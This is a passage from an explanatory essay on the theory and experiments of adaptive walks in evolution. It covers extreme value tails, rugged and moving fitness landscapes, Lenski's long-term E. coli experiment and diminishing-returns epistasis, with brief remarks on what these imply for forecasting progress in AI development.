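The experiment supports the idea that populations tend to skip the smaller improvements. It also suggests that knowing how beneficial each available improvement is does not suffice to predict a step, because a good change that arises often can beat a better one that arises rarely. The model was appealing because it required almost no information about the organism, and adding mutation rates removes some of that appeal.

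### When the tail is not exponential

In *Beneficial Fitness Effects Are Not Exponential for Two Viruses*, Rokyta, Beisel and colleagues (2008) rejected an exponential tail for the same nine ID11 mutations (P = 0.006) and for 16 mutations that allow another phage to infect a new host (P < 0.001). If the tail is exponential, the best mutation should be well ahead of the second best, with smaller gaps further down, but the six best ID11 mutations all had selection coefficients between 0.30 and 0.39. For both sets of mutations, a tail with a firm upper limit fitted better, with improvements of all sizes up to the limit about equally common.

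Extreme value theory allows tails of this kind, which it calls Weibull, as well as exponential ones (Gumbel) and heavy ones (Fréchet), where very large values are much more common. Joyce, Rokyta and colleagues (2008), in *A General Extreme Value Theory Model for the Adaptation of DNA Sequences*, extended Orr's results to all three. Their model has one extra number, κ, which is negative for truncated tails, zero for exponential tails and positive for heavy ones. The average new rank becomes approximately

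1 + (i − 2)(1 − κ) / 2(2 − κ)

This gives Orr's rule when κ = 0. For a uniform distribution, κ is −1 and the rule becomes (i + 1)/3, so a population at rank 10 moves on average to rank 3.7 instead of 3. The shape of the tail therefore has little effect on the rank reached in a single step but a large effect over several steps.

| Tail | κ | Average new rank from rank 10 | Average available improvement after each step |
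|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated (uniform) | −1 | 3.7 | Falls to a third |
| Exponential | 0 | 3.0 | Stays the same |
| Heavy | 0.25 | 2.7 | Doubles |

With a uniform tail, the available improvements are distributed evenly between the present fitness and the ceiling. Larger improvements are more likely to spread through the population, so the average step covers two-thirds of the gap and leaves a third for later steps. The first three gains therefore average about 67, 22 and 7 per cent of the original gap, a steeper decline than in the Fisher example above.

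An exponential tail has no upper limit. As fitness rises, improvements become rarer, but their average gain over the present fitness stays the same. With a heavy tail, the average gain increases as fitness rises.

Seetharaman and Jain (2013), in *Adaptive walks and distribution of beneficial fitness effects*, call these patterns diminishing, constant and accelerating returns. Most earlier calculations assumed that selection coefficients are small, but theirs do not. They found the same patterns when neighbouring genotypes had similar fitness, and John and Seetharaman (2016), in *Exploiting the Adaptation Dynamics to Predict the Distribution of Beneficial Fitness Effects*, found them again in simulations of adapting populations. The formula applies to early steps, while the nearest peak is still far away. Even with a heavy tail, accelerating returns eventually end, because the walk stops when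 no neighbouring genotype is fitter.

These are absolute gains, so an exponential tail still gives diminishing returns in percentage terms. With a heavy tail, absolute gains can grow while percentage gains stay roughly constant.

Biologists have found all three kinds of tail. *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme* describes 48 beneficial mutants of an enzyme that protects bacteria from an antibiotic. The best mutant protected against about 27 times the concentration that the original enzyme did, and the distribution had a heavy tail, with κ between 0.5 and 1. But the study measured resistance rather than reproductive success, and the two may have different kinds of tail. In *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the distribution looked exponential when the starting bacteria were fairly fit but not when their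 fitness was low. Extreme value theory does not cover the second case, because the improvements do not come from the extreme tail.

*The distribution of fitness effects during adaptive walks* describes the Gillespie–Orr theory as one in which mutations have diminishing effects. This summary is common, but the sequence-based model predicts a steep decline in absolute gains only if the tail has a ceiling. If the theory applied to AI development, researchers would need to find out which kind of tail AI improvements have, and results from biology cannot settle that.

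### Several steps in a fungus

The ID11 experiment covered only one step. Schoustra, Bataillon and colleagues (2009), in *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus*, followed whole walks in *Aspergillus nidulans*. Their founding strain carried a mutation that made it resistant to a fungicide but reduced its growth by about 46 per cent in the fungicide's absence. They grew 118 lineages without fungicide for 800 generations and moved a small sample of each to a fresh plate every five days. The bottleneck at each transfer was about 50,000 cell nuclei for half the lineages and about 500 for the other half.

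The researchers measured fitness by colony diameter and inferred the number and size of the steps from how it rose over time. The average walk had 2.2 steps, which agrees with the prediction that walks are short. By the end, fitness had risen by an average of 48 per cent in the lineages with large bottlenecks and 38 per cent in those with small ones.

Successive steps became smaller, by about a quarter each time on an exponential fit, though a straight line fitted almost as well because there were only three steps to compare. In the two lineages where the team sampled new mutants, the share that were improvements also fell as fitness rose. Schoustra and colleagues interpret the shrinking steps as a sign of a truncated tail, which selection towards a single optimum in Fisher's model can also produce. The result is evidence against the constant gains that an exponential tail would give.

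The number of steps is less certain than the decline in their size. Dettman, Rodrigue and colleagues (2016), in *Genomics of Compensatory Adaptation in Experimental Populations of Aspergillus nidulans*, sequenced eight of the evolved strains and found an average of 18 mutations in each, more than eight times the number of steps inferred from fitness. Many of these mutations may have had no effect on fitness, but some apparent single steps could be several mutations that spread together. The original team had considered this possibility. If it explained the large early steps, the decline should have been weaker in the lineages with small bottlenecks, which had far fewer mutations that could spread together, but it was about the same in both groups.

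### Averages and single walks

All of Orr's results are about averages. The rule for the new rank and the formula for the average gain are mathematical results about one step, averaged over every way chance could have assigned fitness to the sequences. The claims about whole walks in the sequence model are averages over thousands of simulations. Orr points out that in a single walk the first step can be ten times as large as the second, even though the averages differ by at most a factor of about two.

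The last step of a walk is often larger than the first, even though steps shrink on average from the first to the second and from the second to the third. Both can be true because a large step is more likely to take the population to a peak and end the walk. A large final improvement is therefore consistent with Orr's theory.

The chance that a walk's second step is larger than its first depends on the tail. With an exponential tail and many available improvements, the chance is about half. With a uniform tail, it is about one in six, even though the average gain falls by two-thirds at each step. In the fungus experiment, the decline in step size was statistically clear across 118 lineages, but a step's place in the sequence explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in its size.

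Repeating a walk many times only partly solves the problem, because the repeats may all take place on the same landscape. The 20 phage populations had an average new rank of just under 4, while Orr's rule predicts 3. The rule averages over many hypothetical sets of nine mutations, but ID11 has only one set. Putting the measured selection coefficients of those nine mutations into Orr's model gives an average rank of about 4.2, which is much closer to the observed average. Orr's model may therefore describe fairly well how likely each available mutation was to spread, even though the general rule was wrong about which mutations were available.

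Shrinking steps are harder for researchers to detect in AI development than for biologists to detect in evolution, because AI development has only one history and nobody can rerun it. A short run of shrinking gains is weak evidence, because even if the sizes of successive gains had no trend, three in a row would come in descending order one time in six.

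## Landscapes with many peaks, a moving peak or no peak

In Orr's model, steps towards a fixed optimum shrink because each one reduces the remaining distance and nothing increases it again. Other landscapes have many peaks, a moving peak, or improvements that never run out, and the predictions for these cases differ greatly.

### A landscape without any pattern

Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, first studied the extreme case of an uncorrelated landscape, where every design's fitness is an independent random number. A good design is then no more likely than a bad one to have good neighbours. Their walks started at the bottom. Orr's sequence-based model makes the same assumption about fitness, but its walks start near the top, where a design has only a handful of better neighbours.

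Suppose a walk begins at the worst design of all, tries neighbours at random and moves to the first one that is better. That neighbour could have any rank, so on average it lies halfway to the top. Half of all designs are still better than it, and so are about half of its own neighbours. The next step again covers half of the remaining ranks, on average, and so on. Each time the share of better neighbours halves, the expected number of attempts doubles. With 1,000 neighbours, the walk goes roughly like this:

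| Steps taken | Better neighbours | Attempts needed for the next step | Chance of already being at a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 500 | 2 | about 0 |
| 2 | 250 | 4 | about 0 |
| 4 | 63 | 16 | about 0 |
| 6 | 16 | 64 | about 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 256 | 2% |
| 9 | 2 | 512 | 14% |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 38% |

Ten steps take about 1,000 attempts, and the tenth step alone takes half of them. Kauffman and Levin put the upper limit on the walk's average length at the base-2 logarithm of the number of neighbours, which is about 10 here. A million neighbours would raise the limit only to 20.

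The true average number of steps is lower. A step leaves half of the better designs on average, but a lucky step can leave only a hundredth of them and save several later steps, while an unlucky one wastes at most one step. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) gives the average as roughly the natural logarithm of the number of neighbours, or about 7 steps for 1,000 neighbours. A walk that always moves to the best neighbour takes only about 1.7 steps, however many neighbours there are. It also ends at a slightly higher peak on average, but it has to check every neighbour before each step.

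Kauffman and Levin compared their estimate with the immune system, which improves its antibodies by mutation and selection during an infection. The relevant stretch of DNA has about 1,000 neighbours, and most studies at the time had found six to eight changes. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because some researchers had found about 30 changes (which they attributed to a few larger rearrangements), and nobody knew whether similar antibodies had unrelated fitness.

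The halving applies to ranks, so it is a firm prediction only about the success rate. The fitness gained at each step depends on the tail of the fitness distribution, as in Orr's sequence-based model.

### Tuning the ruggedness

Real designs usually resemble their neighbours. Kauffman's NK model covers everything from a smooth landscape with one peak to an uncorrelated one. A design has N sites, each either 0 or 1. Every site contributes a random amount to fitness, which depends on its own state and on the states of K other sites. (Nowak and Krug count the site itself, so their K is one higher.)

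Changing one site replaces its contribution, and on average those of K other sites, with new random numbers. If K is zero, only one contribution changes, so the better state for each site doesn't depend on the rest of the design, and there is a single peak. If K is N − 1, one change replaces every contribution, so the new design shares no contributions with the old one. With ten sites, such a landscape has about 93 peaks among its 1,024 designs.

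*Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) points out that interactions are necessary for ruggedness. They are not sufficient, however. In the three-site example at the start, the benefit of each change depends on the other sites, yet there is only one peak.

*Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (2014) notes that on a landscape with a single peak and no interactions, the walk takes exactly as many steps as there are sites in the wrong state. If 500 of 1,000 sites are wrong and all sites matter equally, the walk takes 500 steps, each with the same gain, while the success rate falls from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

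Walks also get much longer when interactions are local. Suppose the 1,000 sites form 100 blocks of ten, and sites interact only within their own block. Each block is a small uncorrelated landscape that takes two or three steps to climb, so the whole walk takes more than 200 steps. If all 1,000 sites interacted, it would take about seven. *Analysis of statistical correlations between properties of adaptive walks in fitness landscapes* (2020) reports that walks are usually longer on correlated landscapes than on uncorrelated ones.

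More interactions between genes can also slow a population down before it gets stuck. In the simulations in *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory* (2024), fitness took longer to approach its final level when these interactions were stronger. According to Kauffman and Levin, in many kinds of system the peaks within reach fall towards the average as designs become more complex, because of conflicting requirements.

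### Jumping off a local peak

A walk can stop at a peak that is far from the best one. Suppose a design has two sites. Genotype 00 has fitness 1.05, 10 and 01 have 1.00, and 11 has 1.10. A walk that changes one site at a time cannot leave 00, but one that can change both sites at once reaches 11 in a single step.

Whether a design is a peak therefore depends on which changes are possible. On the uncorrelated landscape with ten sites, allowing double changes reduces the expected number of peaks from 93 to 18. But it also makes the search larger. A design with 1,000 sites has 1,000 single changes and 499,500 double ones, so if exactly one double change would help, finding it at random takes about half a million attempts.

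Biologists have long wondered how often evolution crosses such valleys. *Stochastic individual-based models* (Bovier and Kraut, 2026) recounts two routes that John Maynard Smith suggested. Two or more mutations might occur together, or a spare copy of a gene might pass through useless versions without harming the organism.

Kauffman and Levin also studied much longer jumps, which change so many sites that the new design is essentially unrelated to the old one. Such a walk never gets stuck, because every design is within reach. But even on a correlated landscape, jumps this long work as they would on an uncorrelated one, so the waiting time doubles after each improvement. The number of improvements after G generations is about log₂G + 1, or 11 after a thousand generations and 21 after a million. Simulations of evolving gene networks closely matched this formula. In a travelling salesman problem,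 which involved finding the shortest route through 100 cities, improvements also grew logarithmically, at about 0.8 times the rate.

In further simulations on correlated landscapes, jumps of intermediate length worked best. Walks with one mutation at a time improved quickly but stalled after about 60 steps. Walks with two or three mutations at a time kept finding improvements for longer, while those with four did worse than those with three, and the longest jumps did worse still. Kauffman and Levin's explanation is that a long jump loses the progress the walk made by finding a good hill. Longer jumps can postpone the end of a walk, but if they are random, improvements still become rarer.

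### A moving peak

The environment often changes while a population is adapting to it. *The Genetic Basis of Phenotypic Adaptation II* (Kopp and Hermisson, 2009) models a single trait whose best value rises at a constant speed. As in Fisher's model, a mutation helps only if its size is less than twice the gap between the population and the best value.

While the population waits for a helpful mutation, the optimum moves further away. As the gap widens, longer mutations become helpful, and all helpful mutations become more valuable and more likely to spread. When one spreads, the gap narrows, then starts to widen again. The gap keeps returning to about the same size, instead of shrinking over time as it does in Orr's model.

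The typical step size depends mainly on one number:

γ = speed of the optimum / (mutation rate × strength of selection × ω³)

where the mutation rate is for the whole population and ω is the typical size of a new mutation. The denominator measures how fast the population is able to adapt. When γ is small, the population follows the optimum closely and only small mutations help. The average step then grows with the fourth root of γ. If the optimum moves 16 times as fast, the steps become only twice as long, but they come eight times as often.

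When γ is large, the population trails far behind the optimum, and almost any mutation toward it helps. Step size then depends on which mutations are available and hardly at all on the optimum. If mutation sizes are exponentially distributed, the average step is twice the average size of new mutations in that direction. Populations usually can't trail this far behind for long, because in the model they already face a high risk of extinction when γ reaches about 10.

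In both cases the steps don't shrink. If a perfectly adapted population starts to follow a moving optimum, the sizes of its first few steps have almost the same distribution as those of its steps in the long run. Kopp and Hermisson also ran simulations in which the optimum eventually stopped, and the steps then shrank as the population caught up.

The first mutations to spread may not be typical of the long run. In *The Genetic Basis of Phenotypic Adaptation I* (2009), which concerns short bouts of adaptation, Kopp and Hermisson found that mutations of intermediate size spread soonest. Small ones have too little advantage to spread quickly, and large ones are harmful until the optimum has moved far enough. The size that spreads fastest grows with the cube root of the optimum's speed divided by the strength of selection. With several traits, the alignment between the available mutations and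 the shape of the peak also matters, according to *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*.

But each step towards a moving optimum only recovers the fitness that the population lost when the optimum moved. The trait keeps changing at the speed of the optimum, while fitness in the current environment fluctuates around a constant level. Whether returns diminish in this model therefore depends on whether one measures the trait or fitness.

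### Improvements that never run out

Fitness itself can rise steadily if the population never runs out of improvements. Desai and the physicist Daniel Fisher (not R. A. Fisher) analysed the simplest case in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (2007). In their model, every beneficial mutation raises the growth rate by the same amount s, whatever mutations the organism already has, and beneficial mutations are so numerous that using some up makes no noticeable difference.

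If a population of N individuals produces beneficial mutations at a rate U per individual per generation, NU of them arise in each generation. In Desai and Fisher's model, a fraction s of these survive the early period when chance can eliminate them. (The fraction was 2s in the models above, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Each survivor adds s to the growth rate, which therefore rises in each generation by

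v = NU × s × s = NUs²

Suppose a population has 10,000 individuals, one in a million acquires a beneficial mutation in each generation, and each such mutation raises fitness by 2 per cent. On average, a beneficial mutation arises every 100 generations, and one that goes on to spread through the whole population arises every 5,000. The terms in the formula stay the same as the population improves, so the next 2 per cent takes as long as the last, on average. The absolute gains in fitness grow, because each is 2 per cent of a higher fitness.

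The formula applies only while each successful mutation has time to spread before the next one appears. In large populations that reproduce asexually, many beneficial mutations spread at once. Two that arise in different lineages cannot combine, so at least one of them is wasted. The speed is then approximately

v ≈ 2s² ln(Ns) / [ln(s/U)]²

With the same U and s, a population of 10 million gains about 0.01 per cent per generation, and a population of a billion gains about 0.014 per cent. A hundredfold increase in population therefore speeds up adaptation by less than 40 per cent. Progress remains steady, but the returns to running more attempts in parallel diminish sharply.

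The steady rate depends heavily on the assumption about supply. If there are only 100 beneficial mutations and a small population has acquired 50 of them, the next one is worth as much as the first but takes twice as long to arrive. However, Desai and Fisher note that the model can still work if each improvement changes which others are available, as long as the new set resembles the old one.

### New dimensions

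New dimensions may make further improvements possible. An organism might acquire a trait it previously lacked or could not vary, for instance because a duplicated gene is free to take on a new function. Fisher's model normally fixes the number of traits, but it is easy to extend.

The squared distance to the optimum is the sum of the squared shortfalls in each trait. Suppose a population starts at a distance of 1 and halves it to 0.5. If a new trait then becomes available and is 1 away from its best value, the total distance becomes √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12, which is more than at the start. The distance has grown because the best possible organism is now better, even though the existing organism is no worse.

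Suppose that each step of a walk closes 20 per cent of the remaining distance and that one new trait appears after each step. If fitness is e^(−z²/2), as before, the gains in log fitness are as follows.

| Shortfall in each new trait | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new traits | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
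| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The first row shows Orr's geometric decline. In the other rows, the gains settle at the level where each step recovers as much as each new trait adds to the shortfall. The gains keep growing only if new traits bring ever larger shortfalls, and they shrink to zero if the shortfalls from new traits shrink to zero.

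More traits also make a mutation less likely to help, but a greater distance from the peak can offset this. In the earlier example with 100 traits, 31 per cent of mutations help at a distance of 1. If the organism gains 300 more traits that are as far from their best values as the original ones, its distance doubles to 2 and the success rate is still 31 per cent. If the 300 new traits are already perfect, the distance stays at 1 and the success rate drops to 16 per cent. New traits therefore make improvement easier only if they are far enough from their best values, and the geometry doesn't guarantee that new traits will keep appearing.

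### Which assumption makes the gains shrink

If the stock of possible improvements is fixed and each success depletes it, the success rate must eventually fall. The gain per step shrinks only under a further condition, which depends on the landscape. In Fisher's model, gains shrink because steps get shorter and fitness flattens near the optimum. On an uncorrelated landscape, fitness must have a ceiling. On a smooth landscape without interactions, some changes must be worth more than others, and the more valuable ones must come early in the walk.

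| Landscape | Gain per step | Success rate | Long-run speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed optimum (Fisher's model) | Shrinks near the optimum | Falls, unless mutations shrink with the gap | Falls towards zero |
| Single fixed peak, equal and independent changes | Constant | Falls as changes run out | Falls to zero |
| Uncorrelated, single changes | Shrinks if fitness has a ceiling, constant with an exponential tail | Roughly halves at each step | Zero once the walk reaches a local peak |
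| Rugged, long random jumps | Depends on the tail, as above | Roughly halves at each step | Keeps falling, but the walk never gets permanently stuck |
| Optimum moving at constant speed | Stable on average | Stable on average | The trait keeps pace with the optimum, but fitness does not rise in the long run |
| Unlimited supply of equal improvements | Constant in percentage terms | Constant | Steady percentage growth |
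| New dimensions keep opening | Shrinks, holds steady or grows, depending on the new shortfalls | Can hold steady if the gap grows with the number of traits | Depends on how fast new dimensions open and how much room they add |

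## What evolution experiments show about shrinking gains

Each of these landscapes implies a different forecast, and nobody can map the whole landscape of a living organism to see which one applies. But biologists can let microbes adapt to fixed conditions for thousands of generations and measure how quickly they improve. Improvement nearly always slows. Biologists have begun to find out why by putting the same mutation into weak and strong organisms and by counting how many helpful mutations remain.

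### Twelve populations in a constant environment

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each culture into fresh medium with a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The bacteria are asexual and cannot acquire genes from one another, but Lenski notes that each population has had billions of mutations to draw on. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the experiment had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it.

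The researchers keep conditions as constant as they can, so the optimum should hardly move. They also freeze samples at regular intervals. The bacteria revive when thawed, so the researchers can make a population compete against its own ancestor.

Researchers measure fitness by mixing an evolved population with a reference strain and letting them compete for the same glucose. A neutral genetic marker makes one form red colonies and the other white, so counting colonies before and after the competition shows how much each has grown. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates. If an ancestral reference strain doubles six times while the evolved population doubles nine times, the evolved population has a relative fitness of 9/6, or 1.5.

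This measures only competitive success. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor when each grows alone.

### A curve without a ceiling

Fitness rose in visible jumps for about the first 2,000 generations as mutations with large benefits spread, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*. It then rose much more slowly, and many biologists expected it to level off. As late as 2007, *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations* (Silander, Tenaillon and Chao) described a plateau in fitness as the most consistent result of more than two decades of experimental evolution.

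Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this expectation in 2013. They fitted two curves to the average fitness of the populations over 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution*, give the fitted values. One curve is a hyperbola, which has a ceiling:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

The other is a power law, which has none:

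w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is time in generations. Both curves have two adjustable parameters, so neither can fit the data better just by having more of them.

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

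Under the power law, after the first few thousand generations, fitness rises by about 7 per cent each time the age of the experiment doubles, so each further 7 per cent gain takes about as long as the whole experiment up to that point. Each 1 per cent gain in fitness slows later improvement by about 10 per cent.

Between generations 5,000 and 20,000, the hyperbola, which has a ceiling, stays within 0.03 of the power law, which has none. A good fit to the early data is therefore weak evidence about whether fitness has a limit. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski applied a harder test by fitting both curves to only the early part of the data, such as the first 20,000 generations, and using them to predict later fitness. The hyperbola consistently underestimated it, while the power law predicted it accurately.

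In 2015 Lenski and colleagues extended the data by 10,000 generations, with more than 1,100 new competitions involving nine of the twelve populations. They tested the populations against a strain from generation 40,000 instead of the ancestor. Because the competitors were closely matched, each competition could last three days, which made small differences easier to measure.

| Generations | Observed gain | Power law | Hyperbola |
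|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Whole period | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The average fitness of all nine populations rose in both intervals. If we start from the hyperbola's value for generation 40,000, a gain of 5.1 per cent takes fitness to 1.71, slightly above that curve's ceiling of 1.70. The power law did much better but underestimated the gain over the whole period (P = 0.035). The second gain was also slightly larger than the first, whereas the power law predicts a smaller one, but the difference between the observed and predicted slowdown was well within the range of chance.

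These results rule out a low ceiling of one particular form, but not a higher one. Lenski and colleagues note that even if the power law continued for millions of generations, the bacteria would grow no faster than some species already can under ideal conditions. A population approaching a limit of, say, three times the ancestor's fitness could look much the same at this stage as one with no limit.

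The trend also doesn't seem to depend on how biologists define fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compared fitness per generation, the usual measure in this experiment, with fitness per daily growth cycle. In a hypothetical example, one measure could level off while the other kept rising. In the real data, both showed the same long-term trend. But they ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every time point, and even gave different results for which population was fittest overall. Fine comparisons between populations are therefore less reliable than the average curve.

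### The same mutation in weak and strong bacteria

Fitness gains could slow because mutations succeed less often, because each successful mutation adds less, or both. To test for diminishing-returns epistasis, in which the same mutation raises fitness less in a fitter organism, biologists have to insert that mutation into organisms that differ in fitness.

*Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation* (Chou, Chiu and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with the bacterium *Methylobacterium extorquens*, which can live on methanol. The researchers replaced a set of enzymes it needs for this with a set from another species. The altered strain grew on methanol at only a third of the normal rate, so it had plenty of room to improve. Over 600 generations, eight populations of this strain gained an average of 67 per cent in fitness.

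The researchers then sequenced one bacterium with a fitness of 1.94 and found nine mutations. They studied three of these separately and treated the other six as a single change, then built and measured all 16 possible combinations of the four changes. Each change on its own raised the altered strain's fitness by 10 to 51 per cent. Three of the four became less valuable as the fitness of the background rose, but none became harmful. The landscape of these 16 combinations had a single peak.

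Khan and colleagues reported similar results from Lenski's experiment in *Negative epistasis between beneficial mutations in an evolving bacterial population* (2011). They combined the first five mutations to spread through one of the populations. The larger a combination's expected benefit, the further its actual benefit fell short. One of the five mutations instead became more beneficial in fitter bacteria. Chou and colleagues counted diminishing returns for seven of the ten changes in the two studies and increasing returns for two.

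Chou and colleagues found no comparable pattern within a single gene. Earlier work had combined five mutations in an *E. coli* gene for antibiotic resistance, and their effects had no clear relation to how resistant the bacterium already was. Some mutations could either raise or lower resistance, depending on which of the others were present.

Neither study used a random sample of mutations. Draghi and Plotkin (2013) point out that such experiments reveal interactions only among mutations that spread in the same population, and these may not be typical. Natural selection had already favoured the combination, so the researchers were unlikely to find mutations that ruined one another's effects. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* also reports that the benefit of mutations in the same five genes depends on how common the mutant is in the population, so a single number doesn't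 fully describe a mutation's benefit.

### Fitness as a predictor of further gains

Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014), in *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*, studied both the rate of adaptation and the effects of single mutations in yeast. They let 432 lines evolve from one clone for 250 generations, then picked 64 founders that varied in fitness but differed by only a few mutations. They started ten new populations from each founder and let all 640 evolve for another 500 generations.

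On average, the populations gained 6.6 per cent in fitness, but those with less fit founders gained more. The founder's fitness explained 46 per cent of the variation in these gains. Everything else about its genotype, including which mutations it carried, explained only 4 per cent. The rest came from chance during evolution (29 per cent) and measurement error (21 per cent).

Sequencing of 105 evolved clones showed that populations from all the founders acquired about the same number of mutations likely to have some effect. Populations from fitter founders gained less fitness from them. If the fitter founders had had fewer ways left to improve, their descendants should have acquired fewer helpful mutations.

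The team confirmed this by deleting three genes, one at a time, from 18 strains of different fitness. Each deletion helped the least fit strains most, and its benefit disappeared in strains about 8 per cent fitter than the original clone. The populations also seemed to converge on a fitness about 8 to 10 per cent above the clone's. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues describe this level as a plateau where adaptation slows sharply, and doubt that it is a true peak. They say a population can reach it by thousands of genetic routes.

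They also argue that their results conflict with Fisher's geometric model, except perhaps when there is only one trait. The gene deletions show the conflict most clearly. In Fisher's model, a given mutation always pushes an organism in the same direction. Two organisms can be equally fit because they are equally far from the optimum, but if they are on opposite sides of it, a mutation that helps one will harm the other. In the yeast, however, the effect of a deletion depended almost entirely on the strain's fitness. The finding that equally fit founders adapt equally fast seems less damaging to the model, at least in its simplest form, where the distance to the optimum determines both fitness and the prospects for improvement.

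Later work has extended the pattern. *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness* describes an experiment with yeast exposed to arsenite, a poison. Researchers took 464 strains, each lacking a different gene, and introduced two more deletions that help yeast tolerate arsenite. They concluded that diminishing-returns epistasis explains why fitter strains adapt more slowly. The review *Epistasis and evolution* reports that in many experiments a mutation's benefit falls roughly in a straight line as the fitness of the background rises. According to *Evolution of resistance under alternative models of selective interference*, successive mutations bring smaller benefits in a wide range of bacteria, fungi and viruses, including the fungus discussed in the earlier section on step sizes.

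### How the supply of improvements changes

The yeast experiment lasted less than a thousand generations and tested three genes that mutate often during adaptation. *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (Couce, Limdi and colleagues, 2024) covers a much longer period and most of the genome. The team inserted short pieces of DNA at random positions in the genomes of bacteria from Lenski's experiment. An insertion usually disables the gene it lands in. The team created more than 100,000 different insertions covering over 78 per cent of the genes, let the mutants compete together, and used sequencing to track which became more common.

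One set of tests used the ancestor and bacteria from the same population after 2,000 and 15,000 generations, when fitness had risen by about 25 and 50 per cent.

| Bacteria tested | Insertions that helped | Insertions that harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 6.8% | 20.5% |
| Generation 2,000 | 4.3% | 21.0% |
| Generation 15,000 | 3.2% | 19.6% |

The success rate fell by more than half, with most of the decline occurring in the first 2,000 generations. The share of harmful insertions hardly changed. Results were very similar in a second population with a different set of beneficial mutations.

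Couce and colleagues also found that the set of helpful insertions changed almost completely. Of those that helped the ancestor, only 5.9 per cent still helped at generation 2,000, while about 77 per cent had become neutral and 17 per cent harmful. Many others had become helpful, and about nine in ten of the insertions that helped at generation 2,000 had been neutral or harmful in the ancestor. Measurement noise would exaggerate this turnover somewhat, but it persisted when the researchers allowed for noise around neutrality.

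One reason for the turnover is redundancy. Helpful insertions in the ancestor often fell in groups of genes that work together. Once one mutation has switched off an unnecessary process, another that would switch it off brings no further benefit. Redundancy makes it harder to explain the new improvements, but they help explain why fitness has kept rising for so long. If the ancestor's helpful mutations had been the only ones possible, the populations should have used up most of them early on.

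The distribution of benefits also changed. An exponential distribution fitted the benefits of helpful insertions in both sets of evolved bacteria but not in the ancestor, much as it had fitted only the fitter *Pseudomonas* bacteria. This would imply constant gains, as in Orr's model with an exponential tail, only if the distribution kept the same scale from one step to the next.

A rough calculation suggests that the growing rarity of helpful mutations explains only part of the slowdown. The percentage growth rate of fitness, according to the fitted power law, fell to about a seventh of its value between generations 2,000 and 15,000, while the share of insertions that were helpful fell by only about a quarter. Desai and Fisher's formula for large asexual populations also implies that a fall in the supply of helpful mutations should slow adaptation much less than an equal fall in the benefit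 of each one.

The calculation is rough because insertions rarely produce the subtle adjustments that single-letter changes can make. Couce and colleagues estimate that mutations that disable genes made up more than half of the early adaptive mutations in Lenski's experiment but only about a quarter of the later ones. Helpful insertions may therefore be a poor guide to the supply of improvements in later generations.

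Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, interpret the first 50,000 generations differently. They propose that diminishing-returns epistasis slowed the gains early on, after which mutations accumulated steadily and their benefits stopped shrinking. This would fit the similar gains before and after generation 50,000. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived the power law from a different model, in which benefits shrink throughout and helpful mutations in separate lineages compete. In the long run, Good and Desai's model allows steady percentage growth, while the power-law model implies that the slowdown continues.

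### A physical cause or a statistical one

Biologists disagree about why the same mutation helps a fitter organism less. Some explanations are physiological. Chou and colleagues could see part of the problem in *Methylobacterium*. The altered cells had too much of the foreign protein, and they were often unusually long, curved or branched. All three mutations with shrinking benefits reduced these defects, while the fourth, whose benefit did not shrink in the same way, had no effect on them.

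The researchers therefore modelled fitness as a benefit minus a cost. They estimated the cost at 0.141 by adding the foreign enzymes to normal bacteria that had no use for them. They defined the altered strain's fitness as 1, so its benefit had to be 1.141. In the model, each mutation multiplies the benefit and the cost by its own fixed factors. A mutation that halves the cost would add about 0.07 to fitness, but a second that halves the remaining cost would add only 0.035. This model accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in fitness among the combinations, compared with 64 per cent for a model in which each mutation always changes fitness by the same proportion.

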